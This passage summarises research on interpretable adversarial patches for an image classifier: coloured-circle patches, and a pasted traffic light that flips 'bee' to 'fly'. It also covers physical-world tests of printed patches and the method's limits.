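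A patch designed to make a network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. An ordinary pixel-by-pixel patch for the same task was mostly fine texture with no coherent object. The circles suggested that the network might classify a bee alongside colourful balls as a fly. To test this, the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. This changed the network's classification from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

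Using a traffic light tests an interpretation more strongly than looking at a pattern does, because the traffic light contains none of the hidden texture that an optimised patch might have. It also exposes a context-dependent link between concepts. Patches made to turn traffic lights into flies looked different from those made to turn bees into flies, so what counts as evidence for "fly" depends on what else is in the picture.

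The patches also worked in the physical world. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half the average for digital images.

The method replaces the norm budget with other restrictions. It can find only what the generator can draw, and people must guess which real object each patch resembles. For most of the pasted-object tests, the researchers tried up to ten pictures and displayed the six most successful results out of 50 photographs. The tests therefore show that such associations exist, but not how common they are.
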